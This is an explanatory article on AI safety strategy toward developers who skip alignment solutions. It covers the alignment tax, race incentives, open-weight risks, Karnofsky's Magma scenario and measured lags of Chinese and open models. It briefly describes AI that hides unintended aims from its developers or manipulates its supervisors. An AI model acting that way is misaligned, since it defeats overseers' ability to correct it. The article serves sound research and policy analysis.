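# How AI safety plans deal with developers who will not adopt a working alignment solution

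## Why one developer's alignment solution is not enough

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers intend. It gets harder as systems get more capable. People can check and correct a weak system's work, but a very capable system might pursue aims that nobody gave it and hide them until it is too late to correct them. An *alignment solution* is a method that reliably aligns AI systems of a given capability. The definition is limited to a given capability because a method that works on one generation of systems may fail on the next.

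If one company finds an alignment method that works for very capable AI, its own systems are safe, but other developers don't have to use the method. If AI of that capability can cause a global catastrophe, a single project that doesn't use the method could be enough to cause one. Someone therefore has to find a solution, and all the leading developers have to use it. Someone also has to deal with everyone else who can build or run equally capable AI, by persuading them, stopping them or defending against what they build.

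A *less careful developer* is any company, group or state that can build or run dangerous AI and does not apply an alignment solution that works. The term covers ignorance as well as recklessness. Joe Carlsmith, in an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, describes each developer as having a capability frontier (the most powerful systems it has built) and a safety range (the most powerful systems it could build safely). A developer is safe as long as its frontier stays within its range. A developer that discovers a new alignment method widens its own safety range, but other developers' ranges widen only if they get the method and use it. Carlsmith adds that the incentives to take risks get worse as the number of developers grows.

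Some evidence suggests that safety methods can exist and go unused. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), a statement with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, says that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. Those incidents mostly involved ordinary harms, and developers might well give more attention to a method that prevents catastrophe. But whatever kept them from using the cheaper and simpler methods would also be an obstacle to adopting that one.

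### The alignment tax

The obvious obstacle to adoption is the *alignment tax*, the extra cost, delay or loss of performance that a developer accepts by using an alignment solution. Wiktionary traces the term to a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky.

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), written while he worked at OpenAI, Jan Leike described three kinds of alignment tax: lost performance, the cost of development (staff, computing power, human feedback) and delayed deployment. He suggested measuring lost performance by the extra computing power an aligned model needs to match an unaligned one. If the aligned model has to produce two answers and keep the better one, it uses twice the computing power, and the tax is 100%. Leike guessed that turning GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a version trained to follow instructions,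 cost 5 to 20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop. The procedure took about nine months for GPT-3, and about three months once OpenAI could reuse the code and data. He thought even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a market where customers switch suppliers easily.

The alignment tax can also be negative. Human evaluators preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) to a plain GPT-3 with 175 billion. Developers have reason to adopt this kind of alignment on their own, since customers want it. It is much less clear that they will adopt protection against catastrophe, which customers cannot see in the product. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), which compares alignment techniques by how they can fail, argues that some techniques that avoid widely shared failure modes carry a high tax, and that private companies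 at the frontier are unlikely to accept it for fear of falling behind. Competitors may therefore be least willing to adopt the most dependable solution.

Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, defines the alignment tax mathematically. The paper assumes that a model represents safety, and each of its capabilities, as a direction in the space of its internal states. The tax rate τ is the squared length of the part of the unit-length safety direction that falls within the space spanned by the capabilities. It is 0 if the safety direction is at right angles to every capability direction and 1 if it lies entirely within that space. For a fixed amount of change to the model, a developer can get √(1−τ) of the largest possible safety gain without reducing any capability, which is 90% at a tax rate of 0.19. Young also splits the tax into a part that reflects a real overlap between safety and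 capability and a part that comes from packing many features into too few dimensions. The first part remains as models get larger, but the second shrinks if the number of capabilities grows more slowly than the number of dimensions.

If that is right, a developer with smaller models would give up more than the leader does to use the same method, which is a problem for any plan that relies on that developer adopting it. But Young derives these results from the assumption about directions and does not measure them in real models.

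According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Alignment tax*, Christiano thought people could respond to the tax either by getting developers to accept it or by reducing it. Much technical work aims to reduce it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), for instance, presents a technique that adds synthetic text to a model's ordinary training data, on the reasoning that developers are more likely to use methods that are simple and sacrifice little capability. Reducing the tax helps with developers who reject a solution because of the tax, but others reject it for different reasons.

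### Who might decline, and why

A *trailing developer* is one whose best model is behind the most capable one, and a trailing company that wants to catch up has little time for safeguards. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may lose ground to firms that put speed first. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes disclosure and verification rules for laboratories, but notes that a laboratory adopting them alone bears the burden and gets nothing back from competitors that do not. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, adds in *Global vulnerability* that whoever deploys first by cutting corners gets all of the benefits and bears only a small fraction of the added global risk. Even people who understand the danger may rush. A developer that expects a worse rival to deploy soon may cut corners to get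 there first, and the rival may reason in the same way.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one AI provider that sells access to several competing firms, and finds that competition generally leads those firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider may invest too little, because its fees capture only part of the value its safety work creates. The model covers lower-impact errors, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice, and leaves out catastrophic risks. Underinvestment is probably worse for those risks, because most of the people they threaten are not customers of any of these companies.

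A reader of *Alignment is not all you need*, an essay written at BlueDot, objected that the worry about developers not adopting a working solution is exaggerated. The reader argued that a company that fails to apply a solution it has is in as much danger as one that never had a solution, so it has every reason to apply it. This argument works well for the company that found the solution, which presumably looked for it because it feared the danger, but poorly for a company that thinks the danger is imaginary.

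In *The Checklist* (2024), Sam Bowman, who then led a safety research group at Anthropic, proposed a test based on that kind of disbelief. He called it the LeCun Test, after Yann LeCun, an AI scientist known for his scepticism about such dangers. In the test, another frontier developer adopts a copy of Anthropic's *safety framework*, its published policy on which safeguards it will apply at each level of AI capability, and puts someone in charge who thinks the concern is mostly nonsense. If the framework is well written, the developer should still behave safely, or at least fail in a way that everyone can see. The test is demanding, but it still assumes that the sceptic's company has adopted the framework.

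Persuading a developer to adopt an alignment solution may not be enough if it has already released an *open-weight model*, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The developer cannot recall such a model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a company hosting its own model can install a fix for every user at once, whereas a fix to an open-weight model reaches only those who choose to install it. The developer could therefore release a properly aligned version while every old copy stays in use. Users can also remove safeguards on purpose, and further training on harmless data sometimes weakens a model's alignment by accident.

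Two things limit the worry. First, running and retraining the largest open models takes a lot of *compute* (computing power, mostly specialised chips), which for now confines the most serious misuse to well-resourced groups. Second, Tse and colleagues leave loss of control (AI acting against its operators' intentions when they cannot stop it) off their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. However, Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind their framework, publishes open models, so it has an interest in that conclusion. The evidence also comes from models released so far, and the best open ones are an estimated 3 to 12 months behind the frontier. Open release also has benefits, including for safety, because some alignment research needs direct access to a model's parameters.

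States can decline a working alignment solution for any of the reasons that companies have, but they feel more pressure to move quickly because they fear for their security as well as their market share. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that countries may see a trade-off between safety measures and national capability, particularly when they believe that others are not taking comparable measures. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the United States and China as already keeping the alignment tax to a minimum because each fears that the other will get ahead. Its main evidence is that major laboratories closed safety teams, which shows something about corporate priorities but is weak evidence of what the two governments would do if offered a method that worked.

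A state may also distrust a method that comes from a rival's laboratory. It cannot easily tell whether the method works as described, contains a hidden weakness, or serves mainly to slow the state's own programme. Full publication would help, but where the method depends on how the leading developer trains its models, publication might also help rivals build more capable models.

### Two small calculations

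Suppose that *n* careless projects each have an independent probability *p* of causing a catastrophe over some period. The chance that none of them does is (1−p)^n, so the chance that at least one does is 1−(1−p)^n. For five projects at 10% each, that is 1−0.9^5, or about 41%.

If six such projects start with a total risk of about 47%, and one finds a perfect alignment solution but keeps it to itself, the total falls to 41%. The remaining five would each have to reduce their risk to about 2% to bring their joint risk down to 10%.

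The 10% is an illustration, not an estimate, and real projects would differ. Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. If all five projects would fail for the same reason, such as a flawed technique they all copied, they either all fail or all succeed, and the total drops back to 10%. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* treats shared failures as increasing the risk, but it considers several safeguards against one danger, where a catastrophe happens only if all of them fail. The formula also leaves out any influence of one project on another. A careful developer's AI might protect the rest of the world, or its success might frighten rivals into hurrying.

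Even a project that adopts the solution still carries some risk. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd (2024) points out that an AI that reliably follows orders will follow hostile ones, and he expects the danger to grow with the number of people who can give it orders.

The other calculation is how long a leading developer can slow down to work on safety before its rivals catch up. A *lead* is the time a trailing developer would need, at its current pace, to reach the leader's present capability. If the leader has a lead of *L* months and slows to a fraction *s* of its rivals' speed, the rivals gain 1−*s* months on it every month and catch up after *L*/(1−*s*) months. A six-month lead therefore lasts 6 months if the leader pauses completely, 12 months at half its rivals' speed and 60 months at nine-tenths of their speed.

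A gentle slowdown gives the leader more calendar time, which helps with things that simply take long, such as extended experiments or negotiations with rivals. But if the speed lost corresponds to effort moved from capability to safety, slowing down gently does not increase the total amount of safety work. The leader moves the equivalent of six months of its full effort, whether it does so all at once or a tenth at a time.

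The formula assumes that speeds are steady and that nobody steals or copies the leader's work. Speeds would change under *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. They might also change after a *handoff*, the point at which a developer lets AI systems manage further AI development and its risks. A leader that postpones its handoff while a rival goes ahead could lose its lead in much less time than L/(1−s).

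A rival can also become dangerous before it overtakes the leader. In a safety plan, the *window* is the assumed calendar time before a less careful developer can build dangerous AI. If the leader's present systems are already capable enough to be dangerous, a rival six months behind will have dangerous AI in six months, whatever the leader does. A leader working at half speed will still be three months ahead by then, but that lead helps only if its stronger systems can restrain the rival or protect others from it. If AI becomes dangerous only at a higher level of capability, the window is longer.

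A plan that depends on a lead works only if the leading developer has time to solve the alignment problem and then spread the solution or stop those who refuse it. The leader also has to weigh the risk of acting too soon against the risk of waiting too long. If alignment took the nine months Leike gives for GPT-3, a six-month lead would run out before anyone else had heard of the method. His figure of three months with existing tools would leave the leader three months to deal with other developers. Leike also warned that more capable models will at some point need new techniques, which suggests that nine months is the safer figure to plan with.

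### What a plan can rely on

Published plans for dealing with less careful developers rely on regulation, a lead, hope, or some mixture of these. Under regulation, governments, alone or by treaty, require every developer to apply safeguards or stop. They must then also look for any *covert project*, meaning AI development hidden from an agreement's inspectors. In plans that rely on a lead, a careful developer reaches the solution first and uses the remaining time, and perhaps its stronger systems, for defence, persuasion or *non-proliferation*, which means keeping dangerous AI, or the means to build it, from spreading to more actors. Plans with no mechanism for dealing with the other developers rely on hope. Herd, for example, found none of his readers' suggestions workable and ends by hoping that the first people to talk with a superhuman AI will see the danger and declare a moratorium.

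## Karnofsky's 2022 analysis of cautious and incautious developers

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gave one of the first detailed answers to this problem in 2022. He used the term "deployment problem" for the question of what a developer should do when it may soon be able to build extremely powerful and possibly dangerous AI, and others may be close behind. He treated this as separate from the alignment problem because he expected it to remain after one developer had made its own systems safe.

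Karnofsky used "nearcasting", which meant asking what people should do if *transformative AI*, AI powerful enough to change the whole world, arrived soon and in a world otherwise much like today's. His scenario has two fictional organisations. Magma, a name he borrowed from Ajeya Cotra, is a leading AI company that expects to be able to build transformative AI within a year. IAIA, the International AI Agency, tracks such projects and acts against dangerous ones. It could be anything from a private non-profit to an agency backed by a treaty. Karnofsky assumes that both organisations are competent and well-intentioned and trust each other, which he admits is rosy.

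Karnofsky assumes, without deriving it from data, that Magma has a window of more than six months but less than two years before there is much chance of anyone else deploying transformative AI. The window opens before Magma's own systems are safe, so if it lasts 18 months and Magma spends 12 of them building and aligning its AI, six remain for dealing with everyone else. The scenario can last longer than the window, though, because Magma may be able to stay ahead by using its aligned systems to build better ones.

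### Action risk, inaction risk and the minefield

In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022), Karnofsky describes two risks that Magma has to weigh. *Action risk* is the risk that Magma's own AI causes a catastrophe because its training gave it aims that nobody intended. *Inaction risk* is the risk that Magma holds back and someone else, perhaps less careful, deploys an AI that causes a catastrophe. He says that, in theory, a developer should deploy when holding back would be riskier.

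Suppose other developers would cause a catastrophe with probability *r* if Magma held back, and with a lower probability *r′* if Magma's aligned AI helped to defend against them. Magma's own AI would cause one with probability *a*. If Magma deploys, the total risk is 1−(1−a)(1−r′), which is lower than *r* as long as *a* is below (r−r′)/(1−r′). To use invented numbers, if Magma puts *r* at 30% and *r′* at 10%, that rule lets it deploy an AI with up to a 22% risk of causing a catastrophe. If it puts *r* at 60%, with *r′* still at 10%, the limit rises to 56%. The rule therefore allows a company to take more risk when it thinks its rivals are more reckless, and the company makes all of these estimates itself. Karnofsky warns that developers will easily convince themselves that their own systems are the safer ones.

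*Racing through a minefield* (2022), a shorter version for general readers, compares developers to people racing across a minefield. Each wants to be ahead, but anyone who moves too fast can set off a mine that endangers them all. Karnofsky hopes the careful developers together can always *contain* the others, which means stopping them from deploying misaligned AI or stopping that AI from causing a catastrophe. He doesn't want careful developers to give up building AI, because they would soon have weaker systems than the developers they need to contain.

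Karnofsky would find the situation nerve-racking even if the alignment tax were low, with safe systems taking only about 10% more effort than dangerous ones, because so many developers might try to skip the extra effort.

### Before anyone has aligned transformative AI

In the first phase, Magma works mainly on aligning its own systems. Most of what it does about less careful developers is preparation, and almost none of that work requires legal power.

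Security matters a great deal because anyone who steals the parameters of Magma's model can use it without taking Magma's precautions. Karnofsky thinks that protecting the parameters from state hackers could require far more than a company would normally spend on security.

He also wants Magma to choose what it shares and with whom. It should widely publish information that mainly makes AI safer, such as alignment techniques that have worked. It should limit who sees demonstrations of what its systems can do, since an impressive one may spur a less careful developer to hurry. It should not share its systems' parameters with anyone who might misuse them. Some information is harder to handle because knowing how to align powerful AI often overlaps with knowing how to build it. Karnofsky would share such information with careful competitors and keep it from the rest, but he leaves open how Magma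 should decide who is careful.

Magma can try to persuade other developers with evidence, such as a demonstration of an AI system that exploits security holes or manipulates its supervisors. It can also offer competitors a merger, a share of its profits or an exchange of information, within the limits of antitrust law. Such deals should become easier once it is clear that Magma is likely to develop transformative AI first, but they appeal mainly to companies that would like to slow down.

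IAIA monitors the leading projects, but needs their permission if it is only a non-profit. It can publicly criticise or endorse a company, and an endorsement might help the company recruit staff or even obtain compute. A developer that turns IAIA away loses these advantages and perhaps some reputation. IAIA can compel audits and shutdowns only if a government gives it legal backing.

Karnofsky suggests how that backing might come about. In his scenario, researchers develop tests for dangerous AI, and the leading companies promise not to deploy anything that fails them. Employees and investors then expect newer companies to make the same promise. Governments eventually write it into regulations and treaties and look for violations abroad, much as the United States watches for signs of other countries' nuclear weapons programmes.

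### After one developer has it

The second phase begins when Magma has transformative AI that is reliably aligned, while others may still deploy AI that is not reliably aligned. Karnofsky avoids calling the alignment problem "solved" at this point, since Magma could still fail to align its next systems.

Magma's main new tool is *defensive deployment*, which means deploying safe AI widely and quickly to reduce the harm dangerous AI can do. Magma's systems could find and repair security holes before a misaligned AI exploits them, look for signs of such an AI in data Magma can access, and compete with it for money and customers. They could also develop cheaper alignment methods for Magma to share. None of this requires legal power, but Magma must have a lead and keep it. The defence depends on careful developers together having at least as much capability and as many resources as the developers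 they are defending against.

IAIA could turn Magma's method into a standard. Any system above a certain capability would have to do at least as well in alignment tests as it would if its developer had used the best known technique. This proposal comes closest in the analysis to making other developers adopt a working solution, but it depends on IAIA's power to enforce it. Under a voluntary scheme, the standard would apply only to companies that join, which are probably not the ones Karnofsky is most worried about. IAIA would need legal power to hold the others to the standard, and also to require security audits or place AI monitors inside other organisations.

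As an intermediate option, Karnofsky mentions selling some of Magma's products only in states that let IAIA monitor AI projects and shut down those that break the rules. A lead would give Magma bargaining power, although a state that expects to catch up within months might wait rather than agree.

Karnofsky gives several reasons why this could fail. Alignment methods may stop working as systems become more capable. Attack may be so much easier than defence that a few dangerous systems cause a catastrophe even when safe ones have several times their resources. Less careful developers may also invest more and pull ahead.

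If that happens, IAIA would advise or authorise governments to suppress dangerous AI projects around the world, with threats of military intervention or cyberattacks if necessary. This would take more than a lead over other developers or the powers of an ordinary regulator. Asking governments to do this is also risky, because a government that learns how powerful the technology is may decide to deploy it before its rivals do. As a last resort, Karnofsky can imagine Magma deploying AI that it knows may be misaligned, on the grounds that other developers' AI is even more likely to be misaligned. He wants a high bar for this, since whoever decides will be biased towards acting first.

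Partly suppressing incautious developers may also gain less time than one would expect. In a comment that Karnofsky published in a footnote, Carl Shulman, who advised him on this work, considers a developer that ignores the rules and has a sixteenth of the leader's resources. If the effective computing power behind AI grows fourfold each year, in two years that developer can do as much damage as the leader can today, because 4² is 16. Cutting its resources to a sixty-fourth of the leader's would add only one year. Shulman still thinks a few extra months could be valuable if people use them to get alignment working.

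### Once misaligned AI threatens nobody

In the third phase, the risk from misaligned AI is very low everywhere, and many developers probably have advanced, aligned systems. The main danger now comes from people, including governments, who use obedient AI to seize power. Magma might support a coalition of governments that it trusts, and IAIA might try to broker a settlement over who governs what. Karnofsky doesn't explain what would stop a careless new developer from bringing back the risk of misaligned AI, so presumably the monitoring and defences of the second phase have to stay in place.

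Two researchers who worked through Magma's position in detail estimated its chance of avoiding an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 25% and 56%. These estimates are low given that Magma is safety-minded and starts ahead of everyone else.

### The careful, successful company and its critics

Much of this depends on a company like Magma existing. In *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky argues that one company could improve the situation enormously by being both successful and careful. If it were months ahead, it could put its money, its best people and its AI systems into safety research and publish the results. He concedes that success and caution arguably conflict, because most of the things a careful company should do don't help it stay ahead.

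Karnofsky also has a stake in the answer. His wife is a co-founder and the president of Anthropic, which presents itself as this kind of company, and he has worked there since January 2025.

A reader of the post worried that every AI company would present itself as the careful one and use the idea to justify more capability research. Karnofsky agreed this was a concern. Elsewhere he admits he knows no failsafe way to tell which companies' leaders deserve trust, because until AI is dangerous, any of them can say they must move fast now to do good later.

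Even an honest company may be wrong about its own position. The two researchers who assessed Magma's chances imagine one firm with a 10% chance of producing well-aligned AI and another with a 4% chance. After building and testing its system, the first firm will probably think its chance is below 4%. (With a perfect test, it would find the system misaligned nine times out of ten.) It should then prefer to let the other firm try. The researchers therefore suggest that companies agree in advance to deploy whichever company's system turns out to be best aligned. *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, a later plan that reuses the name Magma, lists willingly letting a competitor overtake it as one possible end point for the company, though this is a lot to ask of a company that has spent years trying to win.

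Another reader argued that a careful company has to keep racing, because it can't attract investors and talented staff while loudly calling for AI development to slow down. It would then oppose any rule that slowed its own progress, and its products would push competitors to hurry. In 2023 this reader guessed that Anthropic's existence had already sped up the arrival of advanced AI by three to five months, mainly by prompting OpenAI to release ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier.

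Karnofsky replied that releasing a product some months earlier doesn't bring transformative AI forward by the same number of months, since research would have continued anyway. He added that large companies have often supported regulation that slowed their industry. But he said that in mid-2022 he had worried about this kind of acceleration. He became less worried once ChatGPT was out and one more company seemed likely to add less speed-up, but he remained ambivalent.

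Karnofsky gave a stronger answer in a July 2025 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He said that the AI race is not a coordination problem in which everyone would rather go slowly, because too many of the developers want to race. If everyone who shares his worries stayed away from AI companies, he expects progress would slow only slightly. This is a reasonable argument that one company's withdrawal would not stop the others, but it doesn't show that the company's participation is harmless. It also weakens his earlier hope for deals between companies. The remaining option is to make safety measures so easy to adopt that competitors use them, and Karnofsky says he sees no way to get the risk very low without government policy.

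The reader who worried about every company casting itself as careful also doubted that a leading company would recognise when to move its resources from capability to safety. Karnofsky replied that people who think about the risks constantly should in theory be able to judge this, but that companies had a lot of work to do to make a pause likely in practice. Another Cold Takes post recommends preparing the company's governance, employees and investors for decisions that reduce profits.

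In the 2025 interview, he declined to name a capability level at which he would pause. If an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to, he personally would stop. If the signs were unclear, he would ask what a pause could achieve, and whether it would lead governments and competitors to act or only make them laugh.

### What has happened since 2022

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky describes a "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that a risk is low but can't show convincingly that it is high either. Anthropic entered this zone in May 2025, when it strengthened its safeguards against people using its models to make weapons. More than nine months later, after a well-resourced randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to expect one threshold to come early enough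 to avoid serious risk but late enough to persuade governments to act.

Some of his assumptions have held up better. Anthropic has so far stayed at the frontier while investing heavily in safety, although Karnofsky said in 2025 that this might not last. The first steps of his route to regulation have also happened. By 2025, almost all the leading companies had adopted some kind of safety framework. California and the European Union have since begun to write parts of such frameworks into law, but nothing like a fully empowered IAIA exists. Karnofsky says he overestimated policymakers' willingness to treat AI as dangerous until proven safe. Anthropic's February 2026 policy reflects this. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports the company's argument that less responsible developers could take the lead if Anthropic slowed down alone.

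Protecting models from theft has proved harder than the scenario assumes. Karnofsky sees no plausible way for Anthropic to secure its models against state-backed thieves within about two years unless it pauses development, possibly for years, or restricts its models so severely that the effect is similar. He has argued that even imperfect security could make a theft take months, and that a thief would also have to copy much of the software and know-how around the model. A company in Magma's position might therefore have a lead of only those months over a capable state, however far ahead its research is.

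## How far behind trailing developers and open-weight models are

Karnofsky assumed that a leading company would have between six months and two years before anyone else was likely to deploy transformative AI. Several groups now measure a similar lead by testing a trailing developer's best model and working out how long ago the leaders had one that good. Most of their estimates for 2026 fall between three and ten months.

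These estimates are *lags*, meaning the time since the leader reached the trailing developer's present capability. A lead is the time the trailing developer still needs to reach the leader's present capability. The two are equal only if the trailing developer makes that progress as fast as the leader did.

### The measured gaps

The gap between the top companies is too small to measure reliably. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its May 2026 scores, OpenAI's best model had 159 points, Google's 157, Anthropic's 156 and Meta's 155. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, since OpenAI's true score could be anywhere from 156 to 167 and Meta's from 151 to 164.

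A visible gap can also close quickly. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 scored Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, five points above the previous best, or about four months of progress at the recent rate. By 17 November, Epoch had found OpenAI's newly released GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with it. OpenAI can't have built that model in a week, so it was probably never four months behind. A careful leading company should plan on having little or no lead over the other top companies.

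Chinese companies are further behind. Epoch AI found that their models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four. The gap between closed and open-weight models is now almost the same, because the most capable open-weight models are Chinese.

The table below shows the main estimates. Some come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, including those in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Epoch AI did the same for a newer model listed in its *Open-weight models*. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks, eight of them private. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses the index of Artificial Analysis,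 an independent testing company.

| What was compared with the best closed or US models | Source | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models since 2023 | Epoch AI | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| Open-weight models, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4, or 6 on a stricter test |
| Open-weight models on public benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 4 to 6 |
| Open-weight models on private benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 8 to 10 |
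| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI | about 8 |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026, overall | CAISI | about 6 |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026, overall | yaroslavvb | 3.4 |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026, hacking | AISI | 4 to 7 |
| GLM-5.3, October 2026, hacking | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 |

These numbers do not make clear whether the gap is growing. AISI found that the lag in hacking skills had shrunk from between 6 and 10 months in 2025, while Epoch AI found that the overall lag had grown slightly from its pre-October 2025 average of three months. The most recent report, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026), warns that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind because of American export controls and a crackdown on copying from American models.

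Estimates of the lag disagree partly because each group asks a different question, and Epoch AI's data alone can support four, six or eight months. For every day from January to late May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it re-estimated all the scores many times from random resamples of the test results, and counted the open model as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of these runs. This test is generous to the open model and gave a lag of four months. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag rose to six months. The average difference in scores was 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

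The estimates for GLM-5.2 compare the model on its release day with older closed models, which is when the lag is shortest. The lag then grows until the next strong open release. The shortest lag matters most for a safety plan, because a window closes the first time a less careful developer can build dangerous AI.

### Why the real gap may be longer or shorter

Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests, and trailing developers seem to do this more. On CAISI's private benchmark, PortBench, models rewrite command-line programs in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 42%, against 61% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 78% for GPT-5.5. On a well-known public test of graduate-level science, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.8 at 91%. Tuning may not fully explain why the gap disappears, because a test on which every good model scores above 90% can't show much of a difference between them. Z.ai,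 which made GLM-5.2, placed its coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, shows the same pattern. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), it beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published. But when UK AISI / CAISI (2026) asked it to turn 41 known browser flaws into working attacks, it never ran code of its own choosing on the target. The best American models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on answers from Anthropic's model, Claude. Anthropic blocks requests for advanced hacking, so those answers would demonstrate little of that skill. If so, Kimi K3 learned the skills that tests usually measure but not some of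 the skills that make the leading models dangerous.

Unreleased models also make the real gap longer than the measured one. Epoch AI can only score models with enough public results, and it notes that leading companies sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety or commercial reasons. If the leader holds a model back for three months and a trailing developer releases its own immediately, a measured lag of four months is actually seven. Trailing developers may have unreleased models too, and outsiders can't check. But the best American companies have more reason to hold models back, since they have more to lose from copying.

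Other facts suggest that the gap is smaller in practice than the scores imply, at least for misuse. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models it tested, and thinks it slightly underestimated them. They are also cheap. One long simulated attack on a corporate network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker could run the weaker model about 70 times for the same money. Averages hide what repetition can do. In the UK AISI / CAISI tests, Kimi K3 got through 17 of the 32 steps of such an attack on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, but in one of its ten attempts it completed all 32. At that rate, seven independent attempts would have a better than even chance of one success. (A real network would have defenders, who might notice the first six.)

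Interconnects, a blog about open models, finds that these models are very far behind on a few unusual benchmarks and unexpectedly strong on many others. This makes it hard to summarize the gap in a single number. For example, a less careful developer might be nine months behind in general but only four months behind in the one skill that matters.

### What shortens a lead

All these lags describe how far behind trailing developers are while the leaders keep advancing. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, point out that anyone planning a slowdown needs to know how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They divide Chinese developers' capability into a homegrown part, which comes from the developers' own chips, people and data, and a part derived from the United States. The derived part includes gains from smuggled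 chips, espionage, training on the outputs of American models, and using those models in research. If the American frontier stopped advancing, the derived part should stop growing, but the homegrown part would keep growing.

Theft is the fastest way for a leading developer to lose its lead. Someone who steals a model's parameters has the leader's current capability as soon as they can find enough compute to run it, and they may get an unreleased model that no published estimate includes. They don't get the ability to build the next model, so the leader can pull ahead again if it continues development, but if it has paused, the thief has caught up. A stolen model would at first keep whatever alignment its developer gave it, but the thief would probably retrain it to serve someone else, and the alignment might not survive.

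*Distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one, is slower but much easier. Researchers disagree about how much of China's progress it explains. tilmanr and Schaeffer think it deserves particular attention because its effect is plausibly large and American companies could do something about it. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that its importance has been oversold, and that outputs from frontier models give a new model an efficient start in learning to reason but are far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, adds the practical difficulty that the best open-weight models are now good enough to act as teachers themselves, so developers have less need of Claude or GPT (*How distillation is used today*).

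*America First* asks whether slowing American models alone might be enough to slow everyone down, without a treaty, if Chinese progress depends mostly on distilling them. The essay notes a tension between two popular claims, that China will overtake the United States if the United States slows down, and that China's progress comes from copying. Both could be partly true if China can close most of the gap by copying and the rest slowly on its own. The recent crackdown on distillation might have shown how much it matters, but the United States restricted chips at the same time, so either could explain a widening gap.

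Published research also helps followers, and sometimes just knowing that something works is enough. OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained it. By January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model, R1, and had published its method. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap between open and closed models was smallest around then.

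Even without leaks, training gets cheaper every year as researchers find more efficient methods. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a training run that costs a billion dollars today would cost about $16 million in four years, even if chip prices didn't fall. In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5, scored 148 against GPT-5's 150. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained it with about an eleventh of the compute, though its estimate of GPT-5's compute is speculative and some of the saving may come from distillation.

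This helps explain how companies with far less money stay within a year of the frontier. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two leading Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai), combined. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of "fast follow", in which smuggled chips and stolen advances keep China one or two years behind instead of four or five while it builds its own chip industry. The measured lags are shorter than either figure. If the estimate of four or five years is even roughly right about what China could do on its own, then stopping spies, smugglers and distillers all at once would give the United States far more time than benchmarks suggest.

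### What faster AI research does to a lead

Estimating a lead at six months assumes some rate of progress, and that rate may be changing. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research, an early form of recursive self-improvement.

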